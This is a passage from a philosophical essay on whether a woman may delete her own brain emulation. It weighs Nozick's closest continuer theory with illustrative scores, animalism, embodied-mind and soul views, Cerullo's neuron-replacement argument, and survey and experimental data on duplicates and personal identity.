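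This freedom causes trouble when people revise their weights. Barrette imagines a Jewish man during the Holocaust who can save his family only by passing as a Nazi. He can't lie convincingly, so he sincerely becomes one. With his new concerns, he approves of the man he has become, and Nozick's theory then seems to count him as the same person. Barrette doubts that every such change preserves identity, and adds a condition about whether the change is valuable. Without some such limit, Mara could adjust her weights until the rule gave the answer she wanted.

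The emulation could do the same. Coburn (1985), in *Personal Identity Revisited*, considers two close continuers of one man, each of whom measures closeness in a way that favours himself. Coburn says there is then presumably no fact about which of them is that man. If Mara's successors disagree in this way, the fairest weights are probably the ones she had when she lay down in the scanner, because both successors claim to continue her and neither yet had a reason to favour one side, though Nozick's rule doesn't require using those weights.

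### Scoring the original and the emulation

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. Score each candidate from 0 to 1 on how well it continues the pre-scan Mara's psychology, and from 0 to 1 on how well it continues her body. Let *w* be the weight on psychology, which leaves 1 − *w* for the body:

closeness = *w* × psychology + (1 − *w*) × body

| When | Candidate | Psychology | Body | Closeness |
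|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the scan | Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after the scan | Emulation | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98*w* |
| Original has severe dementia | Original | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.65*w* |
| Original has severe dementia | Emulation | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9*w* |

Just after the scan, the original scores 1 whatever the weights are, and the emulation scores at most 0.98, so the original is Mara and the emulation is someone else. There is a possible exception because Nozick requires the closest continuer to be *significantly* closer than any other. If that means a lead of at least 0.05, neither qualifies once *w* is above about 0.97. Someone who cared almost nothing for her body would then have two continuers but no closest one, and so would cease to exist rather than continue as the emulation.

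Now suppose that years have passed and the original has severe dementia. Her body has aged but is plainly the same one, while most of the memories and much of the character of the woman who had the scan have gone. The emulation has changed too, but far less. It wins if 0.9*w* is greater than 0.95 − 0.65*w*, which happens when *w* is above about 0.61. With equal weights the original is still ahead, by 0.625 to 0.45. At a weight of 0.7 on psychology, the emulation leads by 0.63 to 0.495. Since Nozick himself gives psychology great weight, 0.7 isn't an eccentric choice. (An animalist would say that the woman with dementia is Mara whatever the emulation is like.)

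At that weight, the identity premise is true because the emulation is Mara, but the original is no longer Mara. The argument concludes that Mara has the final say on whether to delete the emulation, so the final say now belongs to the emulation, and the original is an outsider even though she holds the password. A relative with the original's power of attorney also couldn't delete the emulation on the ground that it is her. The emulation gains no authority over the original's life, since on this scoring the two are different people.

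The original and the emulation are different people on every other scoring as well, because under the rule at most one of them can be Mara. Changing the weights therefore can't give the original what she needs, which is for both of them to be Mara on the day she presses delete.

It is also possible that neither is Mara. Suppose that "close enough" means a score of at least 0.7. The original with dementia reaches that only if *w* is below about 0.38, and the emulation only if *w* is above about 0.78. At any weight in between, Mara has ceased to exist. At *w* = 0.65, for instance, the original scores about 0.53 and the emulation about 0.59. The emulation scores higher but still falls short of 0.7, so neither can claim any authority on the ground of being Mara.

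These scores all compare the candidates with the woman in the scanner. Following Mara from day to day gives a different result. However far her dementia has progressed, the original on any morning is the closest continuer of the original the night before, because nothing in the emulation has come from the original since the scan. By this comparison, Mara stays in her body. If both comparisons count, the woman with dementia is the same person as the healthy original a year after the scan, who is the same person as the pre-scan Mara, but the woman with dementia isn't the pre-scan Mara. That breaks transitivity, so anyone who applies the rule has to say which comparison decides identity.

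Nozick's second version of the rule, which he calls global, compares whole histories. It favours the longest-lived candidate that is close enough overall, even if a shorter-lived rival was closer for a while. He thought it unfair for someone to be "doomed by an echo of his former self". Parfit's branch-line case, in which the traveller has days to live and his replica has forty years, shows the appeal of this version. But it has an alarming result for Mara, who is healthy. If the emulation will run for three hundred years and is close enough over that whole span, then it is Mara, and the woman who drove home on 1 March is somebody else, even though nothing is wrong with her memory or body. She could change that by deleting the emulation early, because she would then be the longer-lived candidate.

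### Why a third party shouldn't matter

The objection to the non-branching clause, that a person's survival shouldn't depend on somebody else far away, also applies to Nozick's rule. It goes back to an article Bernard Williams published in the 1950s. Suppose Charles seems to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, and we are inclined to say that he is Fawkes. Then Robert appears, and he seems to remember Fawkes's life just as well. They can't both be Fawkes, yet nothing about Charles has changed. Noonan calls the underlying idea the "only x and y" principle, and David Wiggins also defends it. It says that whether an earlier individual *x* and a later individual *y* are the same individual depends only on what those two are like and how they are related.

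Noonan points out that this wording doesn't quite rule out Nozick's view. If the original really is Mara, facts about the original are facts about her, not about a third party, so the principle as worded allows them to count against the emulation. Noonan's 2023 paper on fission avoids this gap with a version on which events elsewhere that have no causal effect on a region can't change how many people are in it.

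In Mara's case, her first forty years, up to the scan, and everything that happens in the virtual room are the same whether or not the original survives. Under Nozick's rule, the number of people in those events still depends on what happens to the original. If the original dies on the scanner bed and the emulation is close enough to be her, there is one person, who begins as a baby and ends up in a computer. If the original gets up and goes home, there are two, because a new person begins in the virtual room.

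Nozick thought he had a decisive counterexample to the principle. The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Nozick imagines that it had twenty members, three of whom kept meeting in Istanbul. In 1943 the three hear that the others are dead and announce that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine others have been meeting in America all along, and they happily admit their mistake. So whether the Istanbul group was the Vienna Circle seems to depend on whether other members were meeting in America.

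Noonan agrees that the exiles react sensibly but doesn't think the case is a counterexample. On his reading, the group in Istanbul claimed a title it turned out not to deserve. Who deserves a name can depend on who else is around, even if a thing's existence never does. That seems right about the Vienna Circle, but it is harder to accept about Mara, who wants to know whether she will wake up tomorrow, not who will get to use her name.

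Nozick also draws evidence from two stories by Williams. In one, A and B go into a machine and come out with each other's memories and character. Most people say that A and B have swapped bodies. In the other, someone tells you that you will suffer terrible pain, but that first you will lose your memories and character and acquire those of somebody else now alive. Most people still dread the pain, even though the same things happen to your body in this story as to A's in the first. Nozick's explanation is that in the first story the person in B's body has A's psychology and is therefore A. In the second, he says, nobody else has your psychology, so having your body is enough to make someone you. The same explanation applies to the dementia example.

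But Nozick also requires the earlier person to be the *later* person's closest predecessor, and Noonan uses this condition against him. If the new memories in the second story came from B, then B is a closer predecessor of the person in A's body than A is. So A doesn't feel the pain, because A has ceased to exist. If exactly the same memories had arisen without coming from B, A could have survived to feel it. Noonan finds it absurd that A's survival should depend on where the new memories came from, and his objection seems right.

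Wiggins has a different objection. Nozick's rule implies that the emulation that exists today would have been Mara if the original had died in the scanner, provided the emulation was close enough. Wiggins thinks this makes no sense, because nothing could have been a different thing from the one it is.

Like Lewis, Nozick thinks a person is made up of brief stages. He answers Wiggins's objection by saying that the candidates are stages, which compete to be Mara's stage at a given time. The stage in the virtual room belongs to someone else but could have belonged to Mara, even though no person could have been a different person. Noonan grants that this meets the objection but thinks it leads to a worse one. If the person now in the virtual room isn't the one who would have been there had the original died, then the emulation should be glad that Mara got up from the scanner. Otherwise it would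 never have existed, although someone with its thoughts would have been sitting in its chair.

A defender might compare the case to a river with two upstream branches. Which branch counts as the river and which as a tributary may depend on which is longer, though the water in each is the same either way. Nobody is troubled that a tributary would have been part of the main river if the other branch had been shorter. So perhaps Noonan's remark sounds absurd only because we forget that "you" names a whole history and not a stage. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, defends Nozick along broadly similar lines. He treats the theory as externalist, meaning that facts outside a person help settle who that person is, and thinks it addresses a problem that no internalist theory can solve.

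This defence is consistent, but it is harder to accept for persons than for rivers. Nobody minds if which stretch of water is the Danube depends partly on comparison. But the theory also makes whether someone who is thinking and afraid existed last year depend on comparison, and that person will reasonably feel that the answer shouldn't depend on somebody else's health.

### Becoming Mara by deleting a rival

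Because identity under this rule depends on rivals, deleting an emulation can change who the original is. With a weight of 0.7 on psychology, the emulation scores 0.63 and the original, who has dementia, scores 0.495. If "close enough" means 0.4, both qualify, but the emulation is closer, so it is Mara. If somebody then deletes the emulation, the original is the only continuer of the woman in the scanner, so she becomes Mara again. Nothing in her body or mind has changed, and she may not even know that there was an emulation.

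So the person who deleted the emulation could argue that Mara is still alive in a care home, which would be a bizarre defence to a charge of killing her. Following Mara from day to day avoids this, because the original didn't grow out of the emulation and so can't be its continuer. But on that reading Mara never left the original, so we also lose the dementia reversal, in which dementia moves her into the computer.

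A similar result arises before a tie occurs. According to Nozick, someone about to divide into two equally close continuers will cease to exist, but she would survive if one of them were missing. That seems to give her an excellent reason to pay to have one eliminated. But Nozick agrees that paying a lot of money for this would be unreasonable.

Nozick explains this by comparison with concepts like solidity. A table is mostly empty space. If there were objects with no gaps, perhaps only they would deserve to be called solid, but since there are none, tables are solid enough. In the same way, Nozick suggests, we care especially about the best available realization of the idea of ourselves. If there is a single closest continuer, we care about that one. If two are tied, each is as good a realization as there is, so our special concern extends to both and we have no motive to get rid of either.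 He calls this seeing the world through "Platonic glasses", because we respond to the ideal that actual things fall short of.

Cooper reports that Parfit thought it could be practically rational for Nozick to get himself to see things this way, if it is more satisfying, but theoretically irrational, because it means reacting to the world as one would like it to be. Cooper replies with Nozick's later theory of rational belief, which counts what a belief symbolizes for the believer as well as how likely it is to be true. On that theory, someone about to divide might rationally believe that both continuers will be her. That belief may help her face the operation, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether someone else may delete one of the continuers, because its rationality depends partly on what it does for her.

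Noonan's criticism is more damaging. By Nozick's own account, the earlier person has no successor in a tie, so the tied continuers have nothing to be the best realization of. Without the terminology, Nozick's explanation is that we care especially about any continuer if no other is closer, which is just the attitude he set out to explain. That attitude also differs from the one in his first description of the puzzle, where our special concern was for a single closest continuer and our concern for everyone else depended only on how close they were.

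Noonan thinks it is irrational to pay to eliminate a rival continuer, for the simpler reason that doing so wouldn't make anyone live longer. On his view, every sufficiently close line of continuity is the history of some person, whatever happens elsewhere. The person who survives alone would also have survived alongside the rival, so eliminating the rival only reduces the number of people. This is a version of multiple occupancy, so it has a drawback too, the crowded scanner room that Sider complained about.

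Even if Noonan is wrong and Nozick's reply works, the reply is about what we should care about. It doesn't change the rule, so deleting a rival can still determine who is Mara. But that wouldn't make the deletion a self-regarding choice. The original could become Mara this way only if she wasn't Mara beforehand, and the emulation she deleted would have been a different person from her all along.

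## Checking identity by the living body or brain

Under Nozick's rule, the original's body counts in her favour, but how much depends on the weights and on who else is around. Animalists drop both conditions and think each of us is a human animal and lasts exactly as long as that animal does. Eric Olson, Peter van Inwagen and Paul Snowdon did much to bring the view into the modern debate, and Snowdon gave it its name.

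"Is" here means numerical identity. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, distinguishes this from the view that an animal merely constitutes a person, as a lump of clay constitutes a statue. On that view, Mara and the animal would share all their matter, but one could exist without the other, so she wouldn't be the animal.

Animalists don't claim that every person is an animal, so they can accept that a god or a robot might be a person. Most of them treat being a person as a phase, like being a teenager, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) explains. A human animal enters this phase at about the age of two and may leave it before dying, for example by falling into a permanent vegetative state. An animalist can therefore accept that Mara's emulation is a person, with all the moral claims of one, and still deny that it is Mara.

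### The thinking animal in the scanner

Olson's main argument for animalism is short. Applied to Mara just before the scan, it goes like this:

1. There is a human animal lying in the scanner.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. Mara is the one and only thinking being lying in the scanner.
4. So Mara is that animal.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Few philosophers deny that there are animals. One could deny it by holding that nothing survives a change of parts, since organisms constantly take in and expel matter. But Olson points out that if there are no animals, then nothing is constituted by animals, and most of the other things we might be don't exist either.

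Sydney Shoemaker denies that animals think. On his view, the typical effects of a mental state must occur in the same being that had the state. If surgeons moved Mara's cerebrum, the large upper part of her brain, into another head, her intentions would produce actions in the new body, so the thinker must have moved with the cerebrum. An animal doesn't move with its cerebrum, so no animal is the thinker. This is a serious argument, but it implies that dogs don't think either, and that a healthy human animal with a mature brain can't use it to think.

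The remaining option is that two beings are thinking in the scanner, Mara and the animal. Then Mara ought to wonder which one she is, because the animal has the same reasons to believe that it is the person. Noonan replies that "I" refers only to persons, so when the animal thinks "I am a person", the thought is about Mara and is true. The animal is then not mistaken, but there are still two thinkers. Noonan's reply also implies that something can be rational and self-conscious without being a person, which makes being a person matter much less than we supposed.

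Animalists have more trouble with the parts of animals. Mara's head is also in the scanner and seems to think, as does all of her except her right leg. An argument of the same form would prove that she is a head. Van Inwagen answers that living organisms are the only composite objects, so there is no such thing as all of Mara except her leg. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Olson admits that this will satisfy only people who already accept van Inwagen's view. The animalist argument therefore gives better support for the claim that Mara is some living thing in the scanner than for any claim about which one she is.

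### Why the animal stays behind

Olson's *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* applies animalism to uploading. A scan may leave an organism unharmed, injure it or destroy it, but it never turns the organism into information and moves it to a computer. On this view Mara was once a microscopic embryo, which is not true of the computer in the clinic or of anything running on it.

According to animalism, the animal on the scanner bed is still Mara one second after the scan, and the emulation is somebody new. The animal is still Mara ten years later, and would be even with severe dementia, in which case Nozick's rule could identify Mara with the emulation instead. Olson and van Inwagen think an animal ceases to exist when its life processes stop, while other animalists, such as David Mackie, think it can go on existing as a corpse. On either view, Mara doesn't become the emulation if the original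 dies.

The identity premise is therefore false from the moment the emulation starts, before the two have had time to diverge. Even if the original deleted the emulation right away, she would not be doing it to herself. Divergence may still matter for reasons other than identity.

Olson's reasoning applies even if we aren't whole animals. He thinks that any material thing can exchange its matter gradually but can't survive losing all of it at once, so a shoe, for example, can't be sent by telegraph. To illustrate the problem, he imagines two societies that each have a scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica, because it thinks the man himself has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein back, to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. Similarly, Mara's clinic would have followed the same procedure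 if it had set out to make a new person exactly like her.

Some defenders of uploading answer that a person is a pattern rather than a material thing, and that a brain and a computer can both have that pattern. That would make the identity premise true. Olson objects that patterns don't change. If we move chairs from a square into a circle, they stop having the square pattern, but the pattern itself doesn't become round. Mara does change, since she falls asleep and wakes up. So at most she is something that has a certain pattern, and the emulation is something else that has it too.

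### If Mara is her brain

The best-known objection to animalism is a transplant case like that of Brown and Robinson. *Personal Identity Theory*, a chapter on bioethics, describes a version in which surgeons move only Alfred's cerebrum, putting it in place of Bill's, and Alfred's old body goes on living without a mind. Many people feel sure that Alfred has moved to Bill's body. But no animal has moved, because the surgeons only transplanted an organ, as they might a liver. So if Alfred did move, he was never the animal.

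Animalists can reply that this feeling comes from cases where minds and bodies stay together. In ordinary life, someone who has Alfred's memories is always the animal that Alfred was, so the memories are excellent evidence of who he is. We may be relying on that evidence in the one situation where it misleads us. Olson adds that cases like Parfit's My Division show that psychological continuity isn't always enough for survival, so the single transplant might be another exception.

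These replies work less well against a variation by Mark Johnston. Halfway through the operation, Alfred's cerebrum is conscious on life support, outside anyone's head, and it seems to be a person. The animalist says that Alfred is the body left on the table without a cerebrum, so the surgeons must have created a new person just by cutting tissue away. When they put the cerebrum into Bill's head, there is again only one person there, so it seems that they can also destroy a person by supplying it with tissue. Jeff McMahan also objects to animalism, citing real cases of conjoined twins who have two heads but share a torso, which he counts as two people and one animal.

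McMahan thinks we are essentially embodied minds. As *Personal Identity Theory* presents his view, each of us begins late in pregnancy, when the brain first becomes capable of consciousness, and ends when the brain permanently loses that capacity. According to *Who Doesn't Have a Problem of Too Many Thinkers?*, Parfit also came to believe that we are roughly the size of a brain. This view might solve the problem of the second thinker, because the animal thinks only in the sense that it has a part that thinks.

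The account has a difficulty of its own. Brain tissue can outlast the mind it supported, so Mara can't simply be a piece of tissue. She has to be the tissue while it is working, or something that the working tissue or the whole animal constitutes. Still, it handles the transplant better than animalism does, and the two theories differ about Mara only in unusual circumstances:

| What happens to the original | Animalism | Embodied mind |
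|---|---|---|
| She is healthy ten years after the scan | She is Mara | She is Mara |
| She has severe dementia but is conscious | She is still Mara | She is still Mara |
| She is permanently unconscious, though her body lives | She is still Mara | Mara has ceased to exist |
| Surgeons move her cerebrum into another body | Mara is the mindless body left behind | Mara is the person who wakes up in the other body |

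Mara is never the emulation, whichever theory we choose. In a transplant, surgeons move the organ that does the thinking, but the clinic left Mara's brain in place and copied information from it. Someone can therefore be certain that Alfred went with his cerebrum and just as certain that Mara stayed in her own body.

The constitution view seems more promising for Mara, because some of its defenders think that we can survive without any continuity of matter. An animal might constitute her at first, and part of a computer later. But Olson objects that this doesn't explain how a material thing could survive such a change. The view also brings back the problem of branching, since an animal and a computer could then constitute her at the same time, in different places.

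### Souls and undiscovered facts

Richard Swinburne holds that someone remains the same person by having the same soul, an immaterial thing that continues through time. Identity is then a further fact, beyond anything we could learn about Mara's body or psychology. If a soul can't be in two places, at most one of her successors has hers. It seems natural to suppose that her soul stayed with the woman who went home, but no test could confirm this.

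*Personal Identity Theory* raises a problem for belief in souls. In experiments, patients who have had the main connection between their brain's hemispheres cut appear to have two separate spheres of consciousness, and it is hard to see why cutting nerve fibres would divide an immaterial thing. The original might suggest that one soul is present both in her kitchen and in the virtual room. The emulation would then be her, but neither of them could have any evidence for it, and each would know nothing of half of her own experience. The mere possibility that they share a soul is a poor reason to let her delete a conscious being that objects.

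There may also be undiscovered facts about identity. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) compares personal identity with fatherhood before genetics. If a woman had had several recent partners, people in some societies might reasonably have thought that being her child's father meant only acting as the father and being treated as one. The discovery of DNA supplied a further fact, which many people and legal systems now consider important. Kent suggests that a science of consciousness, if one ever exists, might do the same for identity. It might imply that a person can have only one successor, even if two candidates function identically, or that an emulation on an ordinary computer isn't the person whose brain it copies.

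Kent doesn't predict either discovery, and he allows that science may never strictly refute a definition based on psychological continuity. His analogy to paternity supports this caution, since DNA can show which man is the biological father, but people still disagree about when that matters more than having brought up the child. A discovery about consciousness could leave a similar disagreement about Mara. Still, both of the discoveries he gives as examples would count against the original's claim.

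### Replacing neurons one at a time

Cerullo, who defends branching identity, builds on an argument by Chalmers to oppose any theory that ties a person to a biological brain. In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one by one with tiny machines that respond to every signal just as the neurons did, so your behaviour stays the same. If experience required living tissue, yours would fade away while you went on insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that experience depends on how a brain is organised, not on what it is made of.

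Cerullo turns this into an argument about who is having the experience. He calls it the popping-qualia argument. Philosophers use *qualia* to mean the felt qualities of experience.

1. The machines take over from the neurons one at a time. The surgeons switch each neuron off but leave it intact.
2. If only the biological brain carries the person, then at some point after halfway her stream of consciousness ends. A new subject begins, with false memories of her life.
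3. The surgeons can reverse the process by switching the neurons back on. They repeat the cycle at an increasing pace, eventually taking 30 milliseconds or less for each step. People perceive events within about 40 milliseconds of each other as simultaneous.
4. A new subject could therefore pop into existence in the middle of the briefest possible experience. It could also begin halfway through understanding a difficult sentence, without the awareness it needs of the first half.
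5. The brain's organisation never changes, so neither does behaviour, and nobody could ever report that anything odd had happened.

Cerullo thinks a biological theorist must either accept all this or say that nobody lasts longer than a moment. He finds both unbelievable.

The fourth step is the weakest. Cerullo grants that the new subject would have exactly the same experiences as the old one. If so, the new subject has the beginning of the sentence in working memory and understands all of it. It wrongly believes it was there when the sentence began, but a false belief about one's past can feel the same as a true one. So a biological theorist can agree with Chalmers that organisation determines what an experience is like, and still deny that it determines whose experience it is. On this view, subjects can replace one another without anyone noticing, which is odd but not contradictory.

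An animalist can also reject the second step, because nothing special happens to an animal when half its neurons are off. Olson thinks an animal with an artificial limb is a slightly smaller animal with something inorganic attached. By the same reasoning, a woman with a largely artificial brain is still the same animal if her life processes continue, so no new subject has to appear. But the machines aren't part of the animal, and by the end they are doing all the thinking, which is awkward for animalists because their main argument begins with the claim that the animal thinks.

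Someone who thinks we are brains could instead reply that, if material things can exchange their matter gradually, perhaps a brain could slowly become artificial and still be the same thing. They could then consistently accept that we survive gradual replacement while denying that anyone survives as a scanned copy. Olson doubts that anyone believes this. Even if it is true, it doesn't make the emulation the same person as the original, since nobody replaced any part of her brain.

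Even if Cerullo is completely right, the identity argument still fails, because on his account the brain and the upload soon become different selves.

### Giving up identity and keeping the psychological ties

The original may still be able to use biological theories. Olson denies that the relation that makes us the same animal is also the one that matters in practice. David Shoemaker's *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism* (2016) describes one of Olson's examples, in which surgeons move a prince's cerebrum into a cobbler's head. According to Olson, the man who wakes up isn't the prince, but the prince would have reason to care about him as he cares about himself, and we could blame the man for what the prince did. The prince's wife would visit the man in hospital, and he would bring up the prince's children and pay the prince's bills.

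Olson thinks much the same would be true if the prince had died during the operation and technicians had later put his preserved cerebrum into a perfect replica of his body. The replica wouldn't be the prince, but people would still treat him as the prince. So perhaps our feeling that people go with their cerebrums is about concern, blame and social life, which usually follow psychological continuity, and is weak evidence about identity.

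David DeGrazia also defends the biological view, but he ties identity more closely to practical concerns. He argues that in the world as we know it, nobody can have a continuing mental life without a continuing biological one, so biological identity is at least necessary for responsibility and self-concern. Shoemaker replies that this explains very little. Breathing and circulation keep a wrongdoer alive, but a past act is hers because of how the desires and intentions behind it are related to her present ones. DeGrazia's argument also doesn't cover Mara's case, since her emulation remembers and plans without a heartbeat. White (2020), in *Personal Identity and Self-Regarding Choice in Medical Ethics*, reads both Olson and DeGrazia as letting psychological continuity settle practical questions.

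The original could therefore argue instead that, strictly speaking, the emulation isn't her, but that they have the psychological ties that matter in practice. On this view, the emulation counts as her for practical purposes, so what she does with it is still her own business.

This gives up the identity argument, whose second premise was about what Mara does to someone who is the same person as her. She needs a new premise, that close enough psychological ties to someone make that person's life her own affair. Olson's examples don't support it. The man with the prince's cerebrum acquires a family, some bills and possibly some blame, but nobody gains the right to dispose of him. As with Relation R, any reason these ties give Mara to care about the emulation is also a reason to keep it running.

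The psychological ties would also support the emulation's claims at least as much as the other successor's. The prince's old body is mindless and makes no competing claims, but both of Mara's successors have her memories and plans. If memories and plans entitle someone to Mara's bank account and her sister's visits, the emulation is entitled to both too. Psychological ties also come in degrees, so any authority based on them should weaken as the two successors diverge. An argument from strict identity, had it worked, would have worked just as well after ten years.

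Shoemaker also argues that our practical concerns don't all depend on the same relation. He discusses Marya Schechtman's example of a woman who goes on loving her mother through severe dementia, when little of the mother's earlier psychology remains. Responsibility seems to require much more psychological continuity than that. So even if blame and self-concern follow psychological ties, the original would need a separate argument that authority over someone's life does too.

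She could claim another kind of authority, like the limited power parents and guardians have over other people. But they are supposed to use that power for those people's benefit, and she doesn't intend to use hers for the emulation's benefit. Once she admits that the emulation isn't her, Mill's reasons for the authority premise favour the emulation.

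## Reaching a judgement when the theories disagree

While the original is alive and healthy, the theories give these answers about the emulation:

| Theory | Is it the original? | Is it the pre-scan person? | Does the identity premise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity with its normal cause | No | No | No |
| Psychological continuity without branching | No | No | No |
| Parfit on what matters | An empty question | An empty question | Only as a way of talking |
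| Multiple occupancy | No | It is one of two people who were in the scanner | No |
| Stage theory | No | The pre-scan person will be it | No |
| Branching identity | For an instant at most | Its consciousness continues hers | For an instant at most |
| One person with two bodies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person as a type | Same type, different token | Same type, different token | Only in the loose sense |
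| Closest continuer | No | No, except perhaps on the global version | No |
| Animalism | No | No | No |
| Embodied mind | No | No | No |
| Constitution | Depends on how it handles branching | Depends on how it handles branching | Not without further argument |
| Soul or other further fact | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The theories disagree about when Mara began and what would end her, but almost all of them imply that the original and the emulation are two people. So her judge can doubt the identity premise without knowing which theory is right. Counting the theories on each side proves little, since several are variations on one idea. It matters more how much confidence to place in the few that support the premise.

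Only one description gives Mara a plain yes. Parfit finds that description coherent but thinks it distorts our concept of a person. The type view gives her a yes in the loose sense. Goldwater (*Uploads, Faxes, and You*, 2021) argues that uploading a person is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book can have many copies. Goldwater adds that this conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity, because they assume that a mind is a concrete particular thing.

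### What philosophers and practitioners think

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* report how 1,785 philosophers answered a survey in 2020. The response rate was 23.2%, according to a description of the data on Hugging Face. Three of the questions bear on Mara's case. The percentages count everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and some people chose more than one.

| Question | Answers | Respondents |
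|---|---|---|
| "Personal identity: biological view, psychological view, or further-fact view?" | Psychological 43.7%, biological 19.1%, further-fact 14.9%, other 31.6% | 1,615 |
| "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?" | Survival 35.2%, death 40.1%, other 25.5% | 1,575 |
| "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" | Survival 27.5%, death 54.2%, other 18.8% | 1,016 |

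The psychological view is the most popular, but "death" is the most popular answer on uploading. Doubts about consciousness may explain some of that mismatch. In the same survey, only 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems are conscious, and 27% rejected or leaned against it. A philosopher who thinks the emulation would not be conscious will naturally answer "death", but we are assuming that Mara's emulation is conscious. Others may reject the question because they think replacing a brain with a digital emulation is impossible, as one philosopher does in PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*. The teletransporter is therefore probably a better guide to opinion about identity, because the traveller arrives with a biological body, but "death" is ahead in that case too.

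Neither survival question includes an original who is still alive, so only the "death" answers apply fairly well to Mara's case. If an emulation isn't Mara even when it is the only candidate, it is hard to see how leaving her body alive could make it her. But someone who accepts Nozick's rule or the non-branching clause can say that Mara survives a destructive upload and still deny that she is the emulation when her body stays alive. The 35% who chose "survival" for the teletransporter are therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on support for her premise than as an estimate of it.

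People who work on preserving the dead are much more optimistic. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports a survey of 22 people in that field, out of 46 invited. They were asked for opinions on "whole brain emulation as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done optimally. Thirteen mostly or fully expected it to be revival with continuity of experience, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival. That is 73% to 23% in favour, but the group was very small and the researchers expected it to be more hopeful than scientists in general. Respondents with no interest in biostasis for themselves had to guess the answer of someone they knew who had signed up. The paper also reports an earlier survey of people interested in cryonics, about half of whom thought an emulation would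 be them in the ways that matter.

A preserved patient has no healthy original at home, so this question also leaves out Mara's rival. A "yes" to revival doesn't imply that branches are disposable. According to the same paper, some proponents of emulation think any branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and that ending it would be a death. The paper also mentions the danger of having your mind run on a system controlled by someone who may not have your interests at heart, and points out that this is more worrying if you believe the emulation would be you.

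### Asking the public about duplicates

Several experiments have used stories with two living candidates. The first results seem to favour Mara. *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (Weaver and Turri, 2018) reports six studies with online participants in the United States. In one story, a machine on Earth scans a man called Derek, and his house is then empty. One figure steps out of a machine on Venus and hugs Derek's wife, while another steps out of one on Mars and hugs his mother. Of those who read this version, 70% said Derek hugged both women, but only 56% ticked both planets when asked where he was.

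In a later study, the two figures spent a second, an hour or a week apart before one fetched Derek's shirt and the other his trousers. The length of time made no difference, and 82% of participants overall agreed at least somewhat that the same person had fetched both. This is the most favourable finding for Mara because it concerns how the two figures are related to each other, not just how each is related to the earlier Derek.

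But that story ends with a single man on Earth holding the shirt in one hand and the trousers in the other, so the two branches have apparently rejoined. Parfit already accepted that there is only one person in a case like that, but Mara's branches never reunite. Weaver and Turri also didn't test what happens when the two figures develop different beliefs, preferences and memories, though they suggest that drastic psychological change might lead people to call them different persons.

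People's answers also depend on whether the original survives. In *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, De Freitas and Rips (2024) challenged the earlier results with a case much closer to Mara's. Participants imagined that scientists had made a perfect copy of their body and brain, and that the copy woke up while the original was still alive. When asked which one was them at the end, 87% said the original and 13% said both. When the researchers used a story like Derek's, in which the original disappears, "both" was again the most common answer, at 62%.

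The answers also depended on the story's point of view. Among participants who read what it is like to wake up as the copy, 33% said they were the copy and 25% said they were both. Among those who read an outside description, the figures were 6% and 13%. These figures combine versions in which the original lives with versions in which the scientists kill it. A judge who hears only from the woman in the kitchen may be similarly influenced by her point of view.

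De Freitas and Rips conclude that people think of a person as a single individual, and that those who answer "both" often don't mean that one person is in two places. When they asked some participants to imagine being in two houses at once, only 26% reported imagining two consciousnesses. The others imagined a single one, for example switching between the scenes or watching them on a split screen. This is weak evidence about identity, because being unable to picture something, such as four dimensions, doesn't make it impossible. A result from another experiment also fits their conclusion badly. Among participants who identified with the copy after the original died, 23% switched to the original when the scientists in the scenario revived it, but 41% switched to "both".

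De Freitas and Rips also asked about privileges. In Derek's story, 57% said both figures could get into bed with his wife, slightly fewer than the 62% who said both were Derek. Neither question was about whether one figure could get rid of the other.

When the two candidates differ, people give most weight to the mind. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, asked 1,525 people to imagine an accident that splits them in two and divides their memories, psychology, body, friends and possessions between the resulting people. In one of their two studies, participants had to choose one of these people as heir to an inheritance. Having the original memories multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 9.5, the original psychology by 3.7 and the original body by 1.6. If we convert these figures into weights for the closeness formula, leaving out friends and possessions,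 the mind gets about 0.89 of the weight. With the scores used earlier, the emulation would then be Mara if the original had severe dementia, but the two wouldn't tie just after the scan. Many participants, though not most, identified with both of the resulting people.

### How much ordinary judgement can settle

These experiments count against philosophers' claim that nobody could believe one person is in two places. They may also help predict how families and juries would treat an emulation. But if something is true of the original and false of the emulation, they aren't one person, even if 82% of participants agree that they are. At most, that agreement might show that people don't mean strict numerical identity when they say "same person".

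*One but not the same* (2022) argues that "same person" has several uses in ordinary English, which casts doubt on the significance of recent experiments on identity. We might say that an old man isn't the same person he was as a boy and still call both of them "he", which treats them as numerically one. Someone who answers "both" about a duplicate may similarly mean only that each continues the earlier person. Mara needs the further claim that the two are numerically one.

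The practical question also affects which criterion people use. In *How Many of Us are There?* (2014), Tierney, Howard and colleagues gave participants a passage saying either that a person's core identity changes a great deal around the end of college or that it stays stable. Those who read about change thought they would deserve less punishment for having cheated on an exam a year earlier, but the passage didn't significantly affect how anxious they would be about a future root canal. Tierney and colleagues conclude that people use both a psychological and a biological criterion. Despite its title, the paper didn't study duplicates. If they are right, though, Mara might get one answer by asking who should be punished for her past mistakes and another by asking whose pain she should dread, and neither would tell her who may delete whom.

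Even on Nozick's theory, which gives personal opinion a larger role, the weights that matter are Mara's and not a stranger's.

### Comparing the two errors

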